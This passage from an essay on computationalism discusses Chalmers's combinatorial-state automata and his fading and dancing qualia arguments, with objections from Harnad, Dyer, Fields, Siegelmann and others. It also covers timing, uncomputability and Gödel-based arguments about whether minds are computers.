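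Adding inputs only partly solves the problem. A clock alone cannot respond differently to different inputs, but a device that records all its inputs is in a different state after each different series of them. Chalmers shows that such a device, if it also has a dial, implements every automaton that produces the same outputs as the device from the same inputs. For example, one machine might output 0 for every number, while another computes whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine is given a dial and a record of its inputs, it implements the second.

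If minds depended on automata of this kind, two people disposed to behave in the same way would have the same mental states, as long as each carried a video camera and a dial. Functionalism would then hardly differ from behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just having certain dispositions to behave.

### States with parts

Chalmers traces the trouble to the fact that each state of these automata is a single label with no inner structure. The state of a brain or a computer, by contrast, is made up of the states of many parts. He therefore uses what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, or CSA. Its overall state is a vector, which is an ordered list of substates, and each substate has its own rule for what comes next:

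$$S = [S^1, S^2, \ldots, S^n] \qquad\qquad S'^{\,i} = f_i(S^1,\ldots,S^n;\, I^1,\ldots,I^k)$$

Here *I*¹ to *I*ᵏ are the inputs, and *S*′ⁱ is the next value of the *i*th substate. Similar rules give the outputs. A physical system implements a CSA if it meets these conditions:

- It has a separate part for each substate, and each part occupies its own physical region.
- The physical states of each part correspond to the possible values of its substate.
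- For every combination of substates and inputs, being in the corresponding physical condition would reliably cause the system to move to the right next state and produce the right output. This includes combinations that never occur.

A small example is a counter that rings a bell at every fourth press of a lever. It has two substates, H and L, each of which can be 0 or 1. L changes at every press, and H changes only if L was 1 when the press came:

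$$L' = 1-L \qquad\qquad H' = \begin{cases} H & \text{if } L=0\\ 1-H & \text{if } L=1 \end{cases}$$

| [H, L] before the press | [H, L] after the press | Bell |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | [0, 1] | Silent |
| [0, 1] | [1, 0] | Silent |
| [1, 0] | [1, 1] | Silent |
| [1, 1] | [0, 0] | Rings |

Two wheels with two resting positions each could implement this, if a catch let the lever turn the H wheel only when the L wheel was at 1. Suppose someone starts the wheels at [0, 0] and only ever presses the lever twice, so the wheels never reach [1, 1]. They still implement the CSA only if a press at [1, 1] would have returned both wheels to 0 and rung the bell. If the bell had rusted solid, the machine would have gone through the same states without implementing the CSA. Some philosophers find it odd that a part that was never used could matter to a mind, and Chalmers acknowledges that Tim Maudlin's argument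 to this effect needs a separate answer.

A single wheel with four resting positions could also ring a bell at every fourth press, and so behave identically to the machine with two wheels. It would implement a simple automaton with four states, but not the CSA, because it does not have two parts. In the machine with two wheels, someone could turn the H wheel by hand and leave the L wheel alone, and the rules would determine what happened at the next press.

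The conditions become very demanding for larger CSAs. Chalmers considers one with 1,000 substates that can each take ten values. Each of its 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible overall states must lead to the right one of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ successors. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would satisfy these constraints at less than one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰) to the power of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Chalmers accepts that every object still implements some trivial computations, and that a desktop computer implements many computations at once, such as a text editor and a clock. He needs to show only that very few objects implement any given complex computation, and the CSA conditions seem to establish this.

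Egan (2012) argues that computational models of cognition typically do not satisfy Chalmers's notion of implementation. She also thinks that computational explanation can survive the triviality objection without that notion, once we consider how a creature uses a computation when it exercises a cognitive capacity. This may protect the weaker claim that computations explain behaviour, but not the claim that the right computation is enough for a mind. If that claim were true, a wall that implemented the computation would have a mind whether or not anyone used the computation. Chalmers therefore needs a strict account of implementation.

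### What stays the same when the pattern does

A CSA specifies a system's parts, the possible states of each part and how those states depend on one another. Chalmers calls this pattern the system's causal topology. It resembles a map of an underground railway that shows which stations are connected but not how far apart they are.

He calls a property an organisational invariant if it survives every change that preserves the causal topology. Such changes include moving or stretching a system, replacing a neuron with a chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and replacing a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one.

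Most properties are not organisational invariants. An aeroplane on the ground is not flying, even if its parts interact just as they did in the air. If someone gradually replaced the parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern, it would eventually stop breaking down food. Chalmers grants that digestion implements some computation, because everything does. But a computer could implement the same computation without digesting anything, so the computation is not what makes the process digestion.

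He thinks that minds are different, and he argues for this separately for two kinds of mental property. Following the functionalists David Armstrong and David Lewis, he holds that causal roles define psychological properties, such as believing and learning, so two systems with the same causal pattern share them. He makes an exception for properties that depend partly on the outside world. A person who knows that it is raining stops knowing it if someone moves her to a place where it is dry. He thinks this is no problem for computationalism, because the brain alone does not determine such properties either.

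Phenomenal properties, which philosophers often call qualia, are how a state feels, such as the feeling of pain or the look of red. Chalmers does not think that a causal role defines them, so he needs another reason to believe that they depend only on the causal pattern. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) gives two arguments that they do. Both concern systems that share a causal pattern detailed enough to determine all their dispositions to behave. In the brain, this is probably the pattern among neurons.

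The principle he defends does not imply that a conscious silicon brain is possible. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could be true even if only neurons, glia and the like could have the right organisation. It implies only that if something else did have that organisation, it would have the same experiences.

### Fading qualia

Chalmers's first argument starts by supposing the opposite of what he wants to show. It supposes that a silicon system called Robot has the same causal pattern as a conscious person but no experience.

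1. A surgeon replaces one of the person's neurons with a chip that does the same job, and then replaces its neighbours, until only chips are left. The causal pattern stays the same throughout, and so does the person's behaviour.
2. The person has vivid experiences at the start and, as a copy of Robot, none at the end. Somewhere in between, experience either disappears suddenly or fades.
3. If it disappears suddenly, replacing a single neuron can wipe out a whole field of experience. Someone could then switch the experience on and off by swapping one cell. No known fundamental law of nature involves a jump like this.
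4. If it fades, consider Joe, who is about halfway through the series. At a basketball game he exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise and his throbbing headache. But what he actually experiences is pale pink, a distant rumble and a slight twinge.
5. Joe is rational and nothing in him is malfunctioning, yet he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing.
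6. This is so implausible that we should reject the supposition and conclude that Robot is conscious.

The argument assumes that a rational being in good working order is generally right about its own experiences. Chalmers presents this as an empirical fact, and he describes his conclusion as the most plausible hypothesis, not as proven. He sets aside blind people who insist that they can see, because their capacity to form beliefs is damaged. Falling asleep is consistent with the assumption, because mental functioning fades along with experience, and a drowsy person does not believe that she is having intense experiences.

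In Searle's version, the patient realises that he is going blind as the chips take over. He wants to cry out, but hears his own voice saying "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers objects that nothing in the patient could correspond to this realisation. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would do if he were simply enjoying the game, and Searle cannot say that the chips are producing the new thought. Searle's version therefore requires a person's beliefs to change without any change in how the parts of his brain affect one another, which is harder to accept than the loss of experience alone.

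### Dancing qualia

The first argument does not show that Robot's experiences are the same as the person's, because Robot might see blue where the person sees red. The systems in between might then see intermediate colours, and none of them would have to be badly wrong about how vivid or varied its experiences were. Chalmers has a second argument against this possibility, and he thinks it is also the stronger of the two arguments against Robot having no experience.

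1. Suppose that a person sees an apple as red, and that a silicon system with the same causal pattern sees it as blue.
2. Imagine replacing the person's brain in ten equal stages. Ten unnoticeable changes cannot turn red into blue, so at least one stage must make a noticeable difference to the experience.
3. Take the brain just before that stage. Install the silicon circuit next to the neural circuit it would replace, with a switch that puts one or the other in control.
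4. When someone flips the switch, the apple changes from one colour to the other, say from red to blue. If they flip it back and forth, the colours "dance" before the person's eyes.
5. The causal pattern is the same in both positions, so the person does not start, hesitate or remark on anything.
6. But a rational person who is paying attention would be able to notice such a large change in her experience. The original supposition must therefore be false.

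This argument also depends on the premise that the person would have to be able to notice the change. Chalmers warns against rejecting that premise. The molecules in our neurons are constantly changing in ways that don't affect what the neurons do, and if such changes could alter experience without our noticing, our own experiences might be changing all the time.

He admits that the argument does not rule out very slight differences in experience, such as between two neighbouring shades of dark red, or differences at the edge of the visual field, where the person is not paying attention. He thinks it would be arbitrary for experience to depend on material only in these cases.

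### Whether anyone would notice

Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, objects that Chalmers's premise already contains his conclusion. If flipping the switch turned feeling off altogether, the system would still have to say "I am feeling" in both positions, though this would be true in only one, because Chalmers has stipulated that its behaviour stays the same. We therefore cannot tell from the lack of a reported change whether the feeling has gone.

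Chalmers had anticipated part of this. He argues that if noticing is functional, the system cannot notice anything, and that if it isn't, the noticing would be a "thin event" that could not affect anything else in the system. Harnad replies that noticing itself feels like something, and that a difference the system cannot report could still be as great as the difference between feeling and not feeling.

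Harnad overlooks a premise in Chalmers's argument. Chalmers infers the same experience from the same behaviour only by also assuming that people can notice large changes in their experience. There is plenty of ordinary evidence for that assumption, but it comes from cases in which the causal pattern changes too. When a traffic light turns from red to green, different signals pass through the driver's visual system, and they affect what she thinks and does. We have no evidence about what happens when experience changes and the pattern does not, because nobody could report such a case. Chalmers begs the question by extending the premise to these cases, which are the ones in dispute.

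The difficulty is clearest when Chalmers imagines carrying out the experiment on himself. He expects to report that nothing has changed, to become even more convinced of his view, and to have evidence that others would find hard to dispute. But he would give the same report whether or not his experience had changed:

$$P(\text{"no change"} \mid \text{experience stays the same}) = P(\text{"no change"} \mid \text{experience changes}) = 1$$

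A result that is certain on both hypotheses is not evidence for either, so only an argument from plausibility is left. It seems simpler to suppose that experience and judgement always go together than that changing the material separates them. This gives some support to the view that only the causal pattern matters, but someone who already has a reason to think that the material matters can reasonably remain unconvinced.

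Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima raise a different objection in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* (1998). They distinguish a change of experience from an experience of change. Suppose Bob sees an apple as red with his own visual cortex and as blue with a silicon copy. To notice the change when the silicon takes over, he has to remember how the apple looked a moment ago. But remembering how something looked uses some of the same machinery as seeing it, and this machinery is now silicon. Bob therefore remembers the apple as blue and has no reason to think anything has changed.

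They make the same point with a more drastic replacement. Suppose someone instantly destroys Bob's whole body and puts a silicon copy in its place. The copy would be in the same physical state if the original Bob had never existed, so it has no access to his experiences and cannot compare them with its own.

This objection is more damaging to the dancing qualia argument than Harnad's, because it explains how a rational and attentive person could fail to notice a large change. Its drawback is that if memories change along with experiences, we cannot rule out that our own colour experiences are switching back and forth now. Van Heuveln and colleagues leave open whether Chalmers's conclusion is true. Their objection does not affect the fading qualia argument, because Joe is wrong about his current experience, not his memories.

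### Simulated furnaces and simulated thoughts

Harnad also develops his point that a simulated furnace does not heat into a more general argument. He agrees with Chalmers that a computer could simulate almost any physical system, including the brain, closely enough to explain how it works. But a computer that simulates the solar system contains no planets and exerts none of their gravitational pull, just as the equation *x*² + *y*² = *r*² describes a circle without being round. The computer's causal structure is that of hardware running a program. It reflects the structure of the solar system only in the sense that we can interpret its symbols as planets.

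Harnad thinks people make an exception for minds because of the other-minds problem. We can see that a simulated heart pumps no blood, but we cannot observe whether a simulated brain feels anything. Feeling might therefore depend on some physical process, as heating does, and we would be unable to tell. He calls this possibility "dynamism". The process need not be unique to biological brains.

Chalmers agrees about hearts and hurricanes. In his view, a simulation has a property of the thing it simulates if the property is an organisational invariant, and otherwise it only represents the property. Being a hurricane is not an organisational invariant, because a hurricane has to involve wind and air. He also argues that although a program is a set of symbols, the computer running it is a physical system in which circuits and voltages act on one another. If the computer simulates a brain neuron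 by neuron, the physical states that stand for the neurons affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons do.

Dyer makes a similar reply. A tornado consists of particular substances, so a simulation that only processes information about it is not a tornado. But if thought *is* information processing, Dyer argues, a computer that simulates thought is thinking, because simulated information processing is still information processing. Similarly, a pocket calculator simulated on a laptop really does add. Dyer also thinks that intelligence requires the causal structure needed to produce new patterns, so a video of a computer's changing states would not be intelligent, even though it would show the same patterns as the computer.

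He also compares a mind to a Gothic church, whose style comes from how its bricks are arranged and not from what they are made of. Dyer concedes more than he intends here, because he says the bricks have to be able to bear weight, which is a physical requirement and not a formal one. Harnad could say that the parts of a mind also have to meet physical requirements, even if many materials would do.

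A simulation of thinking is thinking if thinking is like adding, but not if it is like heating, and the calculator and furnace examples don't show which it is like. Harnad and Dyer could both accept this. Harnad can, without begging the question, use the furnace to show that feeling *might* be a physical process like heating, because that possibility is enough to block the dancing qualia argument. But he does beg the question when he goes on to treat feeling as such a process and concludes that computation is not enough for a mind. Dyer begs it in the other direction when he takes as a working assumption that the mind is information processing and asks critics for evidence that it requires something more. His evidence is that information processing can produce complex, apparently purposeful behaviour, which leaves open whether it can produce feeling.

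Chalmers does more than either of them to show which comparison is right. His argument is good for states such as beliefs, if their causal roles define them, but for feelings it depends on the premise about noticing.

### How much timing the causal pattern includes

Like Block's table, a CSA leaves out how long the steps take. If every process in a brain ran at half speed, each state would still lead to the same next state, so the causal topology would be the same. The distances between the parts can change too, as long as the parts remain distinct and affect one another in the same way.

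Chalmers accepts some extreme consequences of this. He imagines replacing a brain's neurons with demons that do the same work, then giving each demon more and more to do until a single one maintains the whole pattern with marks on paper. He thinks the system would keep its experiences, though the demon would not share them. Such a system would presumably run far more slowly than a brain, so he is committed to the view that speed does not matter in itself.

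Chalmers's arguments do not quite establish this, as he partly admits. Switching between a neural circuit and one that ran a thousand times more slowly would disrupt the rest of the brain. He suggests speeding up the slow system first and then doing the experiment. But that would show only that the faster version has the same experiences as the person. It would not show whether the original slow version has them too, which is what the experiment was meant to test. He replies that it would be arbitrary if a change of speed could alter experience when nothing else could. Without other evidence, that is a fair reason to doubt that speed matters, but it assumes that the argument has succeeded for every other physical difference.

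The fading qualia argument may work better here. Suppose someone slows a spectator's brain 1 per cent at a time, and slows the basketball game and everything else around her to match. She makes the same judgements as before, in the same order. If her experience faded as she slowed down, she would be as badly wrong about it as Joe. This extends the argument to overall speed, though it still depends on the premise that she would be right about her experiences. It also works only if her surroundings slow down with her, because a game at full speed would give her brain different inputs.

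Timing can also affect the causal pattern itself. In the counter with two wheels, a press at [0, 1] should lead to [1, 0], because a press turns the H wheel when the L wheel is at 1. If the catch engages too late, after the L wheel has moved to 0, the H wheel stays where it is and the machine loses count, ending up at [0, 0]. The delay changes which state comes next, so it changes the causal topology. Timing would matter in the same way for a neuron that fired only if two signals reached it together. Chalmers's account therefore includes timing wherever it affects what the parts do next. It leaves out all other timing properties, and Marcin Miłkowski has criticised it for leaving timing out.

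Chalmers does consider the objection that mental processes may be continuous. He says that the substates of a CSA could take any real number as a value, and that differential equations could replace the step-by-step rules. A differential equation specifies how fast a quantity changes:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = g(x) \qquad\text{or, at half speed,}\qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,g(x)$$

These are different equations, so speed would now be part of the specification, unless the account of implementation allowed time in the equation to run at a different rate from physical time. Chalmers thinks the change is unnecessary because biological systems are so noisy that no mental process is likely to depend on the tenth decimal place of a quantity. A simulation with discrete steps could therefore produce behaviour that the brain might have produced if the noise had been slightly different.

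He also thinks it is largely a matter of terminology whether a fully continuous system counts as computational. But the choice of terms matters, because if speed is part of the computation, a mental difference that came from speed would not refute computationalism.

In an online discussion of Chalmers's paper, *Re: Chalmers: Computational Foundation*, Harnad (2001) considers the suggestion that if speed matters to cognition, cognition cannot be computation alone. He accepts the inference but says it has no strong implications, because cognition would then just be computation that runs fast enough. Computationalism in the strong sense would still be false, but an engineer who wanted to build a mind could still look for the right program, and would then need a fast enough computer to run it.

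## Refutations based on what computers cannot compute

It would count against computationalism if people could do something that no computer can do. Dietrich, who defends computationalism against Harnad, takes it to be the hypothesis that all thinking is the execution of partial recursive functions, which are the functions that a Turing machine can compute. ("Partial" means that for some inputs the machine may run forever without giving an answer.) He says this hypothesis would be false if people's thinking involved solving problems equivalent to the halting problem, and in serious doubt if they routinely solved arbitrarily large versions of the travelling-salesman problem.

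### Halting programs and travelling salesmen

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Running the program is not enough, because one that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow. Suppose that a program H always gave the right answer. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program p and does the opposite of what H predicts for p when p is given its own text:

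$$D(p) = \begin{cases} \text{run forever} & \text{if } H(p,p) = \text{"halts"} \\ \text{halt} & \text{if } H(p,p) = \text{"runs forever"} \end{cases}$$

When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will halt, and halts if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so no program can always predict correctly whether a program will halt. A person who could always do so would be doing something that no Turing machine can do, even with unlimited time and memory.

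The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of towns. A computer can always solve it by comparing every possible trip, but the number of trips grows from 181,440 for ten towns to about 6 × 10¹⁶ for twenty. Faster methods exist, but nobody knows one that is guaranteed to be fast for every large set of towns.

Solving huge instances of the travelling salesman problem with ease would be weaker evidence against computationalism than solving the halting problem, because the salesman problem is computable. Dietrich concedes that people who could do it would strictly be compatible with computationalism. He would reconsider his commitment only because, assuming that P does not equal NP, such people would show that we seriously misunderstand how computers can be organised. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster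 than a fixed power of the length of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check that quickly when given the right evidence, such as a trip within a given budget. A fast method for the travelling salesman problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026), whether P equals NP was still open in early December 2026, but AI had produced proofs on two related questions that autumn. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic announced disproofs of the exponential time hypothesis, which put a limit on how fast any algorithm could solve certain problems in NP. In November, they released computer-checked proofs that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. Neither result settles whether the travelling salesman problem has a fast solution.

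Dietrich's second condition is fragile because it depends on an unproved assumption about how fast algorithms can be. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) notes that hundreds of studies relied on the exponential time hypothesis in the same way. If psychologists had discovered a few years earlier that people could beat the supposed limit, they might have concluded that people were not computers. The October proofs point to the simpler explanation that a better algorithm exists.

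It would also be hard to establish that anyone met the condition. Eurasia Review describes a route through 24,978 places in Sweden that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Researchers could not show that it was the shortest until May 2004, after calculations that would have taken a single computer about 85 years. Someone glancing at a map would have to draw the shortest route, not just a very good one, and the testers would have to know that it was the shortest.

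### The argument from measurement

Dietrich doubts that people will ever meet either condition, because he thinks every process is a computation. He takes his argument from Fields's *Consequences of nonclassical measurement for the algorithmic description of continuous dynamical systems* (1989).

Fields is interested in systems whose states vary smoothly, which seem able to do more than a machine that works in steps. If an observer could measure such a system as precisely as she liked without disturbing it, she could distinguish as many states as she wanted, and could interpret its behaviour as the execution of any program at all. Putnam's rock raised a similar problem. But Fields argues that physics does not allow this kind of measurement:

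1. To interpret a physical system as running a program, we have to pair the program's states with states of the system that we can measure.
2. Measuring a system transfers energy to it, and a more precise measurement disturbs it more. An infinitely precise one would destroy all information about what the system will do next.
3. At a resolution coarse enough to leave the system undisturbed, we can identify only finitely many states on any path it takes. A Turing machine can simulate this behaviour.
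4. At finer resolutions the system behaves randomly, but the probabilities of its transitions describe it completely, and a computer can calculate them.

In a shorter version of the argument, Dietrich says that we can describe at most countably many states, meaning we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. He concludes that every process has a virtual machine that completely describes it, and that a computer could in theory run that machine.

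This does not follow. There are only countably many programs, and each either halts on a given input or does not, yet no Turing machine can work out which ones halt. A process could go through numbered states by an equally uncomputable rule. Fields's argument is stronger for finitely many states, because a machine can follow any rule for those by looking it up in a table. But he has shown only that each path has finitely many states. A system that can receive infinitely many different inputs has infinitely many paths, and a separate table for each path does not amount to one program.

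Step 4 also assumes that the probabilities are computable, which quantum mechanics does not guarantee. In *Computable Functions, Quantum Measurements, and Quantum Dynamics*, Nielsen (1997) constructs measurements and processes that fit the theory's mathematics but would violate the Church-Turing thesis if physical systems realised them. He concludes that either the thesis needs revision or only some of what the mathematics allows is physically possible. Fields's argument requires the second option but gives no reason to choose it.

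The philosopher Whit Schonbein makes the more basic objection that a state we cannot measure may still affect what the system does (summarised in Shores 2009, *Argument from Noise, 4. Three Arguments, 4.2 Argument from Measure*). Fields replies that by "measurement" he means any interaction that transfers energy to the system, whether or not anyone is watching, and he denies that there are any underlying dynamics beyond the observable ones. But that is a contested view of quantum mechanics, so it is a weak basis for the claim that computationalism has to be true.

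### Describing a process and being one

Fields claims that a computation can describe every process. Harnad is willing to accept this, but he points out that English sentences can describe every process too. It does not follow that every process *is* a computation, any more than that every process is a piece of English. He adds that computationalism was supposed to tell us what distinguishes minds from planets, fluids and furnaces, and it does not do this if all of them are computations.

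Dietrich denies that this makes his claim empty. "Everything is made of atoms" is also a claim about everything, but it is substantial, and a keyboard not made of atoms would refute it. Similarly, if his own thinking turned out not to be computing, both computationalism and Fields's thesis would be false.

Dietrich is right that a universal claim can be substantial, but being made of atoms is not what makes something a keyboard, since teapots are made of atoms too. Similarly, thinking could be a computation in the sense that digestion is one, while having a mind depends on the chemistry of the brain. The claim that everything computes therefore does not imply strong computationalism, which says that every implementation of the right computation has the same mental states. If people met Dietrich's conditions, that could refute the strong thesis, but their failure to meet them would give it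 little support.

### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that human mathematicians already do something that no machine can. They rely on a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof that a machine can check. For any such system F that is capable of simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that is true exactly if F cannot prove it:

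$$G_F \iff F \text{ does not prove } G_F$$

If F proved G_F, it could also prove that G_F is provable in F, which amounts to proving the negation of G_F. So if F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its negation, then F does not prove G_F, and G_F is therefore true.

*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes Lucas's 1961 argument that a machine is a concrete instance of a formal system. Lucas argued that for every consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is therefore a truth that the machine cannot produce but that we can recognize. He concluded that minds are essentially different from machines.

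However, we can see only that G_F is true *if F is consistent*, and standard systems of arithmetic can prove this conditional statement about themselves. To do better than F, we would have to know that F is consistent. That may be easy when F is a short list of familiar axioms. But a complete description of how a mathematician reasons would be enormously long, and it might be impossible for her or anyone else to tell whether it was consistent, so she could be a machine without being able to see that her own Gödel sentence is true.

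Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion, which is compatible with computationalism. *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) quotes him as saying that if the mind is equivalent to a finite machine, that machine cannot completely understand its own functioning.

Mathematicians also make mistakes, so the system that describes them might not be consistent. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) recounts Turing's suggestion that the argument would not apply to a machine without a guarantee of consistency. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) notes that mathematicians have to choose suitable assumptions before they can prove anything. This process is fallible and follows no precise calculus, but nothing in Gödel's theorem prevents a machine from doing it.

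In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to repair the argument. Suppose that I am F and that I trust my own methods. Let F′ be F together with the assumption that I am F. I can then conclude that F′ is sound and that its Gödel sentence is true. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, even though it was supposed to cover everything I can establish from the assumption that I am F. So I am not F. The philosopher Peter Koellner argues that reasoning of this kind probably runs into unresolvable problems in logic. Also, as *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) reports it, Penrose's main conclusion is only that mathematicians do not use a *knowably* sound method. They could still use a computable method whose soundness they cannot know.

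Most philosophers and logicians are not fully convinced by either version, according to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), but they disagree about what is wrong with the argument. Lucas's version seems to fail because it assumes, without justification, that we know we are consistent.

### Infinitary minds

Bringsjord (1993), in *People Are Infinitary Symbol Systems*, holds that people manipulate symbols in a way no Turing machine can. Infinitary systems of logic allow infinitely long expressions, such as "0 has the property, and 1 has it, and 2 has it", continued through all the whole numbers. If people reasoned with such expressions, Dietrich's hypothesis would be false. Bringsjord also thinks such a mind could manage well without sensors or limbs, which would make Harnad's hypothesis false too.

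A computationalist can reply that people reason about infinite expressions by using finite ones. The example above ends with "continued through all the whole numbers", and a mathematician's proof about it would be a few lines long and could be checked by a computer. Bringsjord's argument refutes computationalism only if people grasp the infinite expression itself in a way that no finite description captures. It is hard to see what people could say or write to show that they do.

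### Networks with infinitely precise weights

Siegelmann (2003), in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing*, offers a definite mechanism. Her model is a network with a fixed number of units, each of which updates its activity *x* at every step from the activity of the others and the inputs *u*:

$$x_i(t+1)=\sigma\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}x_j(t)+\sum_j b_{ij}u_j(t)+c_i\Big)$$

The function σ leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged, and changes lower values to 0 and higher values to 1. The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* are the weights. If the weights are all rational numbers, these networks can compute exactly the functions that Turing machines can, and one with 886 units can compute every partial recursive function. If the weights can be any real numbers, the networks can also compute some functions that no Turing machine can.

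The extra power comes from the weight's digits. If we number all the programs, we can choose a weight whose *n*th binary digit is 1 if the *n*th program halts and 0 if it does not. The network can extract the digits one at a time by repeated multiplication until it reaches the one it needs. That digit answers a case of the halting problem, but only because the weight contained the answer from the start.

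Nobody has explained how a brain could acquire a weight whose digits are uncomputable. Having infinitely many digits is not enough, since π has infinitely many and a Turing machine can calculate them all. Siegelmann suggests that a network could learn more digits as it runs, but then whatever it learned from would have to supply uncomputable ones. She also argues that the planets follow the exact values of physical constants whether or not we can measure them. That is fair, but it does not show that those values are uncomputable or that neurons can use them.

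Noise is a further difficulty. Siegelmann reports that some kinds of noise can reduce these networks to recognising "definite languages", in which the answer depends only on a fixed number of the most recent inputs. Such a network could not even do the job of Block's parity detector, because after a long series of 1s the most recent inputs are all 1s whether their total number is odd or even. Other kinds of randomness increase a network's power. A network with fractional weights can exceed a Turing machine if it can use a coin whose probability of landing heads is a suitable real number. This is another reason to doubt that Fields can treat random behaviour as automatically computable, though the coin's bias would again have to contain the uncomputable information.

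If brains did work like this, some philosophers would still call them computers. Copeland and Sylvan, in *Beyond the Universal Turing Machine*, argue that there are well-defined computations that no Turing machine can carry out. On that view, Siegelmann's discovery would refute Dietrich's hypothesis about partial recursive functions, but it would not refute implementation-independence, because another system with the same weights might still have the same mind, whatever it was made of.

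### Why finite behaviour cannot show it

Siegelmann proves that the network's result up to step *q* depends on a number of digits in its weights proportional to *q*. For any finite run, cutting the weights off after enough digits would therefore turn them into fractions without changing the network's behavior, so no observation of that run could reveal the extra power.

The same is true of people. Suppose that a person answers *n* questions, x₁ to xₙ, with y₁ to yₙ. However she arrived at her answers, a computer can give them too:

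$$f(x)=\begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } x=x_i \text{ for some } i\le n\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This program is just a table, which might be too big for a brain to hold, but a much smaller program can give the same answers. Imagine that someone correctly says which of the first million programs halt. A computer can match her if it is given the number that halt, which takes only twenty binary digits to write down. It runs all million side by side, waits until that many have stopped, and reports that the rest never will. This might take longer than the age of the universe, but the computer would still reach the same answers, only more slowly.

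Anyone testing whether people can solve the halting problem could confirm that a program halts by waiting for it to do so, but would have no general method for confirming that one runs forever. Dietrich says we have every reason to believe that if people were solving the halting problem, we could demonstrate it. That seems too optimistic. A long record of correct answers might make us suspect that they were, but the case would have to rest mainly on a well-supported theory of how the brain works, in which the brain relies on an uncomputable physical process. Penrose has looked for such a process in quantum physics.

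### Computing the same thing in a different way

Computationalism could still be refuted even if someone proved that the brain computes only what a Turing machine can. Dietrich's conditions concern which functions people compute, whereas the condition that follows from Harnad's tenets concerns two systems that implement the same computation but differ mentally. A mental difference caused by speed or layout would be enough to refute computationalism, even if the systems computed nothing more complicated than counting to two.

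Timing can also, in principle, add computing power. In a paper described in a 1999 mailing-list exchange, David Delchamps imagines two Turing machines whose clocks run at different rates. One machine produces 1s and the other produces 0s. The order in which the digits arrive depends on the ratio between the clock rates, so if that ratio is an uncomputable number, the combined sequence can be uncomputable too. But the view that a mind has to run at a certain speed doesn't depend on an uncomputable ratio. If one clock ran exactly twice as fast as the other, the sequence would be computable, and it could still matter to a mind which clock it ran on.

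## Accounts of computation that include timing and physical structure

If a mind has to run at a certain speed, strong computationalism is false, because a computation in the strict sense does not specify speed. Some computationalists accept that timing may matter but say this sense of "computation" is too narrow. In their view, the length of a step or the smooth variation of a quantity can be part of the computation. A mind that depended on timing could then be entirely computational rather than a hybrid system.

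### Two early replies to Harnad

Patrick Hayes denied that Searle implements the program in the Chinese Room, and he also thought that Harnad had misdescribed computationalism. In *Computers Don't Follow Instructions*, Hayes (1993) calls the absolute separation of program from implementation a caricature. He says computationalists were impressed that the large-scale organisation of software is often largely independent of the hardware's details. He regards computationalism as a direction for research that people might abandon if its results were unproductive, but that no single pair of systems could refute.

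Hayes's main example is a digital camera. The camera turns light into electric charge, lets the charge leak away at a fixed rate, and counts clock ticks until it is gone. This number represents the brightness of the light. If the camera's computer stores numbers in the same way, a symbol in its program can refer to brightness. He concludes that implementing the program on this machine is enough to ground the symbol.

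Harnad replies that a computer connected to a camera is not a camera, and that the camera's connection to the light is too trivial to give it beliefs.

Hayes has shown that a computer's symbols can be reliably connected to the world, but the connection depends on how fast charge leaks in the camera. If two cameras ran the same program but charge leaked twice as fast in one, the same number would stand for a different brightness in each. So either the meaning depends on something besides the computation, as Harnad says, or the leak rate is part of the computation.

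The computer scientist Bruce MacLennan developed a version of the second view in *Grounding analog computers*. In a passage that Hudson (2001) quotes in *MacLennan*, he points out that the voltages in a digital computer change smoothly, while the charge in an analog computer consists of whole electrons. Whether a system is discrete or continuous therefore depends on the level of analysis relevant to the problem. For MacLennan, a computational system has a formal part, consisting of states and rules for changing them, and a systematic interpretation. In an analog computer, the rules are differential equations. The same equation can govern a voltage or the level of water in a tank, so analog computation is as independent of materials as digital computation.

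MacLennan agrees with Harnad that formal relations alone do not give symbols their meaning. But one could hold that a mind consists in following certain equations, with time in the equations taken as physical time. On this view, a system's speed would matter to its mind, but its materials would not. Two systems that followed the same equations at the same rate but differed mentally would refute it.

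In *Harnad responds*, Harnad accepts that an analog computer would escape the Chinese Room argument, but he suspects that its states would still lack meaning of their own, even if it passed the text-only Turing test (T2). He also suggests that an analog machine could hold a conversation only by implementing a discrete, language-like system of symbols. Its continuous changes would then be implementation details, and Searle could memorise the symbols.

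### Timing as part of the mechanism

The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski gives the most detailed argument that a theory of computation should include timing. In *Beyond Formal Structure* (2011), he agrees with Chalmers that a system's causal structure has to mirror the computation it implements, but objects that Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata leave out much of that structure.

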